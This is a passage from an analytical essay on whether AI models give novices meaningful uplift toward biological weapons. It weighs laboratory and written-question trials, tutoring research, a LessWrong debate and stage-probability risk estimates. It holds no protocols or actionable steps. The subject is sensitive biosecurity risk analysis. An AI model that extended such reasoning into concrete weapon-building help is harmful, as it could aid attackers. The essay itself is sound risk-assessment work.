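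If they are right, much of the models' advantage on the other tasks came from integration, meaning locating and choosing the right source. Once both groups had that source, talking to a model had no detectable benefit, just as talking to a tutor added little for physics students with a fitted text. But only about 15 people did this task, and its instructions accidentally left out a required section, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

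Unlike many tutoring experiments, the laboratory trial gave both groups the same amount of time, and almost equal numbers of people dropped out of each. Participants also had far longer with the models than most tutored pupils get with a tutor. Participants sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, so too little conversation is unlikely to explain the result.

"Novice" also means different things in different trials. Half of Hong and colleagues' participants were studying a biological subject, so many were new to the laboratory but had probably taken a biology course. In physics, tutors helped true beginners more than people who had taken a course. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will instead give more help to people with some university biology, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In OpenAI's study, experts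 did gain more than students, though neither gain was reliable. Hong and colleagues tested for such a pattern on the cell-growing task and did not find that the models' effect depended on prior experience.

Both biology trials measured how well participants did with a model's help, and neither tested what they could do after losing access to it. For the written questions, the practice scores of students who used GPT Tutor are therefore a better benchmark than Bloom's figure.

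### Why the written and laboratory results differ

One explanation for the weaker laboratory result is that a text-based model can't easily pass on tacit knowledge. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues think that watching someone work may teach sterile technique, or how to recognise healthy cells, better than a written exchange does.

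But tacit knowledge does not explain why the models seem to have helped with some tasks more than others. Beginners traditionally learn to grow cells from a mentor, so on this view the models should have helped least with that task, yet they seem to have helped most with it. They gave no advantage in assembling DNA, even though part of that task is done entirely on a computer. More than half the control group also grew cells with only the web to help them. This result gives some support to Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, who warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against treating inexperience in the laboratory as a security measure, though very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

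Some of the failures in the DNA task began with a wrong choice at the computer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Of the 60 people in the model group who had requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several items, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 31 of the 60 used the wrong materials or method in their last attempt.

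That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 did. The success rate for the hands-on part was up to 41 percent, about twice what the original count implied. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, so their success rate may not predict how the others would have done. More than half of the 29 still failed, possibly because they lacked practical skill.

Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Participants seem to have noticed eventually. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

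Participants may also have used the models badly. In an account published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, a member of the trial team noted that 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped with troubleshooting. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study also fell well short of what the models could do alone, yet still gained a great deal. Poor use can explain the gap between the two trials only if it does more harm in a laboratory than on written questions. That is possible, because a novice in a laboratory has to notice and describe what went wrong, whereas a written question can be pasted in whole.

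Low statistical power could have made the laboratory trial miss a modest benefit, but it explains less of the gap between the two studies' results. Hong and colleagues' data are compatible with at most a roughly threefold improvement in the odds of success on the core sequence, below the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found. The effect on the laboratory sequence was therefore probably smaller, not just harder to detect.

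Part of the reason may be how much the web helped the control groups. It has many videos and guides to routine laboratory work, which probably helped the control group in the laboratory a good deal. It helped much less with expert-level exam questions, on which people with only the web scored about 5 percent. A model can add more where a search engine does badly, just as a tutor can add more where the textbook is hard to follow.

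The two trials used almost the same models, so the models' age can't explain why the results differ, but it limits how well either result applies to current models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that the 2025 models did much worse with poorly written questions. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models, working alone, score 55 to 61 percent on the virology test where assisted novices scored 28 percent.

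Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Such trials are slow to produce. According to METR, Active Site's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

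## The argument from tutoring, premise by premise

A trial shows what certain models added on certain tasks. The argument from tutoring is more general, because it says that a model could make people more capable even if every fact in its answers was already public. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A tutor adds no information that is absent from books.
2. Tutored learners outperform learners left with books.
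3. A language model does what makes tutoring work.
4. The tasks at issue resemble the tasks on which tutoring works.
5. Therefore, a model can raise a person's ability without providing new information.

None of the premises is quite true as written. But the conclusion is only that a model *can* help, so weaker versions of the premises may be enough to support it.

### Whether a tutor adds information

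A tutor who reads a pupil's answer might say that the pupil has confused a force with the motion it causes. No textbook contains the fact that this pupil made this mistake. A sceptic could therefore argue that tutors provide new information, so we can't use their success to judge the value of restating existing information.

The sceptic is right about tutors, but the point also counts against the repackaging claim. The tutor reached the diagnosis by comparing the pupil's answer with ordinary physics, and a model can do the same with a user's account of a failed attempt. Either a diagnosis counts as new information, in which case a model trained only on public text can provide new information, or it doesn't, and the premise that tutors add none is true. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine which moves are best, but a coach who points out a good move still tells the player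 something useful.

An author can put part of the diagnosis in a book, as VanLehn and colleagues did by writing physics lessons around the mistakes students were likely to make. But a printed list of common mistakes doesn't help readers who make an unusual one, or who don't recognise their own mistake in the list.

Some tutors also know things about the subject that nobody has published, like the scientists who showed others how to build the laser. Their success is weak evidence of how much a model that has only read the published articles can help. But unpublished knowledge probably doesn't explain the gains in Bloom's evidence, because Anania's tutors were undergraduates who taught probability and map-making from the same outlines as the classroom teachers.

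### Whether tutored learners beat readers

Most tutoring studies compare tutored students with students in a class, so the average gain they report is over classroom teaching, not over books. In the few experiments that compared tutoring with a text, tutors beat an ordinary textbook and a text that was too hard for its readers, but they did not reliably beat lessons written for the students' level.

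The premise is therefore false for books in general but well supported for books that don't suit their readers. That is enough for the argument, because people without an AI model seldom have a text prepared for their exact task and level of knowledge. More often they have search results written for other people.

Sceptics can answer that the web has many good beginners' guides, which is true for popular subjects such as growing vegetables. But if good guides make a model unnecessary, a model should help most with subjects that few people have explained to beginners. The biology trials weakly support that prediction.

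### What a tutor does besides explain

Tutors also arrive at a fixed time, correct the pupil's work and notice when the pupil hasn't done any. More than half of Bloom's two-sigma gain came from correction and retesting, which a class can have without individual tutors. If the rest depends heavily on regular meetings and the pupil's reluctance to disappoint the tutor, a chatbot that pupils must choose to open may provide little of the benefit.

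A model can supply some of this by drawing up a timetable, setting quizzes and correcting whatever the user types or uploads, but it can't make the user come back the next day. Attendance was a serious problem even for human tutors in schools, where some pupils got only about a third of the recommended sessions.

How much this matters depends on the user. An adult with a strong reason to finish may not need anyone to keep them working, although Amodei suspects that most would-be attackers lack the patience for a long project. The eight-week laboratory trial can't settle the question, because the researchers scheduled sessions for both groups and so measured only what a model adds when someone else provides the routine.

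Models can also help people by doing the work for them, whereas a tutor who did a pupil's work would be failing at the job. One commenter under *Propaganda or Science* pointed out that a person who wants a custom web application could spend hours learning how to build one, or could ask ChatGPT to write it. A person who only wanted the application would be satisfied with ChatGPT's version. The BCG consultants coded nearly as well as specialists with ChatGPT's help, but they had not measurably learned to do it themselves.

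So a model lacks some of what makes tutoring work but has other advantages. The argument requires only that models do some of what tutors do, such as explaining at the right level and correcting mistakes. VanLehn's review suggests that correcting each step is especially valuable, but a model can correct only the steps the user shows it.

### How an adult working alone differs from a pupil

The debate about AI and biology is mostly about adults with a task to complete, but nearly all the tutoring evidence comes from pupils and students. These differences don't all favour the same side of the debate.

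| How the adult differs | Why a model might add more | Why a model might add less |
|---|---|---|
| Has chosen the goal | Is more willing to keep asking questions | Is more willing to keep searching without a model |
| Has no teacher | Has no other source of explanation | Has nobody to choose the material, set deadlines or notice mistakes |
| Reads better than a child | Can ask clearer questions and check some answers | Can learn more from an ordinary book |
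| Has one task to finish | Needs to understand only that task, and narrow skills improve faster | Gets no credit for a nearly correct result |
| Has the model during the task | Doesn't have to remember the explanation | May copy the model's errors straight into the work |

The lack of a teacher may be the most important difference. Tutored pupils usually also had lessons, so the tutor added to an explanation they had already heard. A model could add more for an adult who has had no explanation. But such adults may not know which parts of the subject they are missing, and they won't necessarily find out from a model that only answers questions.

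Someone planning harm also can't openly ask a teacher or colleague for advice, which makes a private source of explanation more valuable to them. But the need for secrecy cuts them off from supervised practice too, and a conversation can't replace that. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, stresses that delicate laboratory work requires muscle memory and trained senses. Practitioners with decades of laboratory experience told her that biological weapons are very hard to make, and she concluded in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that AI may do little to change that in the near term.

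### An exchange about the real obstacle

In late 2023, commenters on a post by 1a3orn on the discussion forum LessWrong argued over whether making biological weapons is the kind of task a tutor helps with. The main defender of the tutoring comparison was a user called a g, who had co-written a paper for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio about the risks of releasing future models for anyone to download. 1a3orn had criticised the paper because its experiment had no comparison group using a search engine. In reply, a g agreed that such a group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that without one the paper could not show that the models available at the time significantly increased the risk.

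But a g thought 1a3orn had missed why models are useful, and said they were already good enough to tutor people in difficult concepts and the finer points of designing an experiment. Another commenter asked what evidence there was that "tutor-relevant tasks" were the real obstacle, rather than manufacturing, and complained that people on the forum tended to treat ideas as the important part and assume that the long, dirty work of engineering would sort itself out.

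In response, a g divided manufacturing into two parts: getting materials and equipment, and running experiments until something works. An expert tutor helps with the experiments. As a beginner in a synthetic biology laboratory, a g had mostly asked senior students how to check whether an experiment had worked, and rarely how to hold the tools. A model could probably answer the same questions. a g thought materials and equipment were a smaller obstacle than many people supposed.

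This account of where a tutor helps is plausible, but it comes from one person's memory of a laboratory full of experienced colleagues, where a beginner can learn to hold the tools by watching and has no reason to ask. The laboratory trial gives the account mixed support. The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells but no better at assembling DNA.

Lentzos and colleagues, who are sceptical of the AI threat, agree with part of this reply. They write that nuclear weapons rely on materials that behave predictably, whereas living organisms change and respond to how people handle them. They therefore consider skill a greater barrier than materials. That undermines 1a3orn's comparison with uranium, because a government can't lock up a skill the way it can uranium. Troubleshooting is also central, since they think people acquire the skill through long trial and error. They disagree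 with a g about how much of that process a chatbot can shorten.

1a3orn doubted that a tutor who explained weapons would be much more useful than one who explained biotechnology in general. If that doubt is right, removing only the dangerous explanations from a model would achieve little, and an effective restriction would have to cover much of ordinary biology teaching. 1a3orn was objecting to the policy of restricting models more than to the tutoring comparison, and accepted that general explanations might help.

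A commenter with a degree in molecular biology objected that anyone who can accurately follow a model's complicated instructions could find the same information elsewhere. This assumes that finding instructions and following them are the same skill. The biology study with written tasks is weak evidence that they are separate, because the model's advantage disappeared on the one task where everyone received the key paper.

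One commenter asked whether people who were confident that models would not help with weapons would also bet on models having almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years. This is a good challenge to anyone who says that models add nothing to biology, but a sceptic can expect models to speed up research in general, as spreadsheets did, and still doubt that they help with the particular step that stops an attacker. Another commenter, under *Propaganda or Science*, noted that paper and electric light are also useful to weapon-makers, and asked for evidence that AI helps weapon-makers more than everyone else. Someone replied that it is better to compare how much AI helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

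### Help at the easy stages and the hard one

The dispute over the real obstacle matters because a project can fail at any stage. Peppin and colleagues describe a chain that starts with a harmful intention and continues through several kinds of biological work to a release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has three stages. A person has a 50 percent chance of passing each of the first two and a 5 percent chance of passing the third. If the stages are independent, the chance of finishing is:

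0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0125, or 1.25 percent

A model that explains the first two stages well might raise the chance of passing each of them to 70 percent. The person's chance of finishing would then be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05, or 2.45 percent. That is nearly double the chance without the model, but the person would still fail more than 97 percent of the time.

| Help from the model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Chance of finishing |
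|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 5% | 1.25% |
| Good help with the first two stages | 70% | 70% | 5% | 2.45% |
| Perfect help with the first two stages | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| A gain of 0.37 SD at every stage | 64% | 64% | 10% | 4.2% |

However good the model becomes at the first two stages, that alone can't raise the chance of finishing above 5 percent. Going from 50 to 70 percent at those stages takes a gain of about half an SD. A smaller gain of 0.37 SD helps more if it applies to all three stages, because it doubles the success rate at the hardest one. A trial that tests only the easier stages therefore can't show how much a model changes the final result.

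1a3orn illustrated the same concern with a case in which missing knowledge makes up 0.1 percent of the difficulty and some other obstacle makes up the rest. When the chances of passing each stage multiply, the logarithm of each stage's success rate can serve as a measure of its difficulty, because the logarithms add up to the total. On that scale, if the overall chance of success is 1.25 percent, more than 99 in 100 people would pass a stage with 0.1 percent of the difficulty unaided. Knowledge was a bigger obstacle than that in the laboratory trial, where about half of the participants with models were still using the wrong materials or method in their last attempt at the DNA task.

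Real stages are not independent, since a person who is good at one is probably good at the next. The number of stages also affects who is likely to succeed. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled a chain of stages that both weak and powerful actors might attempt. They found that a biological attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of stages falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. An AI model that made a whole stage trivial could therefore change the threat more than one that made every stage slightly easier.

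Montague (2023) responds that creating a biological agent capable of very serious harm takes a research and development programme large enough for intelligence agencies to detect. If that is right, a lone person's chance of succeeding at the last stage is far below 5 percent, and tutoring in the earlier stages would raise the overall chance of success very little.

### A high threshold and unequal gains

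The stage calculation is for one person, but the danger also depends on how many people are skilled enough to succeed. In the earlier example of a test with a threshold 3 SD above the average, raising everyone's score by 0.37 SD more than tripled the share of people who could reach it, from 0.135 percent to about 0.43 percent.

This assumes that everyone gains equally, which tutoring studies give little reason to expect. The table shows four cases, three of which have the same average gain.

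| Who improves | Average gain | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.135% |
| Everyone, by 0.37 SD | 0.37 SD | 0.43% |
| Only the less skilled half, by 0.74 SD | 0.37 SD | 0.135% |
| Only the more skilled half, by 0.74 SD | 0.37 SD | 1.2% |

The same average can therefore mean either no change in the number of capable people or a ninefold increase. In the third case, all the help goes to people who remain far below the threshold. Much of the tutoring research may resemble that case, because most programmes were for pupils who had fallen behind. The Nigerian trial, in which the strongest students gained most from a chatbot, looks more like the fourth case.

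Nobody has measured how much tutoring helps people who start 2.5 or 3 SD above the average at a task like this, and a bell curve may describe such rare people badly. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says the real risk depends on "who these tools will help the most". A model that mainly helps trained scientists makes a fairly small group more capable. One that brings complete beginners up to a dangerous level would affect far more people, but it would have to help each of them much more.

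### From adding something to adding a lot

One fair comparison is enough to refute the claim that explaining public information adds nothing. In one such comparison, physics students learned more from a computer tutor than from a standard textbook. In another, novices answered more biology questions correctly with a model, although some of the models' answers may not have been available on the web.

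A sceptic can still argue that a model only saves time, and that a patient person would eventually succeed without it. Short experiments can't refute this, and even the eight-week laboratory trial left it unclear whether the models enabled more people to grow cells or only helped them do it sooner.

Showing that a model adds a lot takes much more. The model has to help at a stage that stops people, and the people it helps have to be close enough to succeeding for the gain to matter. Someone also has to say how large a gain would count as a lot.

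Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, attempts this for one scenario, an epidemic caused by a lone person or a very small group. Righetti counts a model as a "lab coach" if a randomised trial shows that it enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a certain kind of virus. Righetti roughly estimates that 1 percent could do so without the model, so the share would rise to about 11 percent. If a model could also help design a workable plan, and nobody took further precautions, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent.

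These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for the higher estimate is 0.15 to 13 percent a year, and the calculation assumes that people without a doctorate in laboratory biology would be twice as likely to try. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Still, the framework lets us ask whether the gains from tutoring would be large enough.

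On a bell curve, going from 1 to 11 percent takes an improvement of about 1.1 SD, which is three times the average effect of human tutoring and a little over half of Bloom's. The average tutoring effect, 0.37 SD, would raise the share only to about 2.5 percent. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a model could add something, but the average tutoring effect is much smaller than the gain that worries Righetti.

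A model could still exceed the average tutor, especially if people keep using it while they work. The laboratory trial found no sign of a gain as large as Righetti's, but it doesn't quite rule one out. Raising the internet-only group's success rate on the core sequence by ten percentage points would almost triple the odds of success, which is barely consistent with the trial's data.
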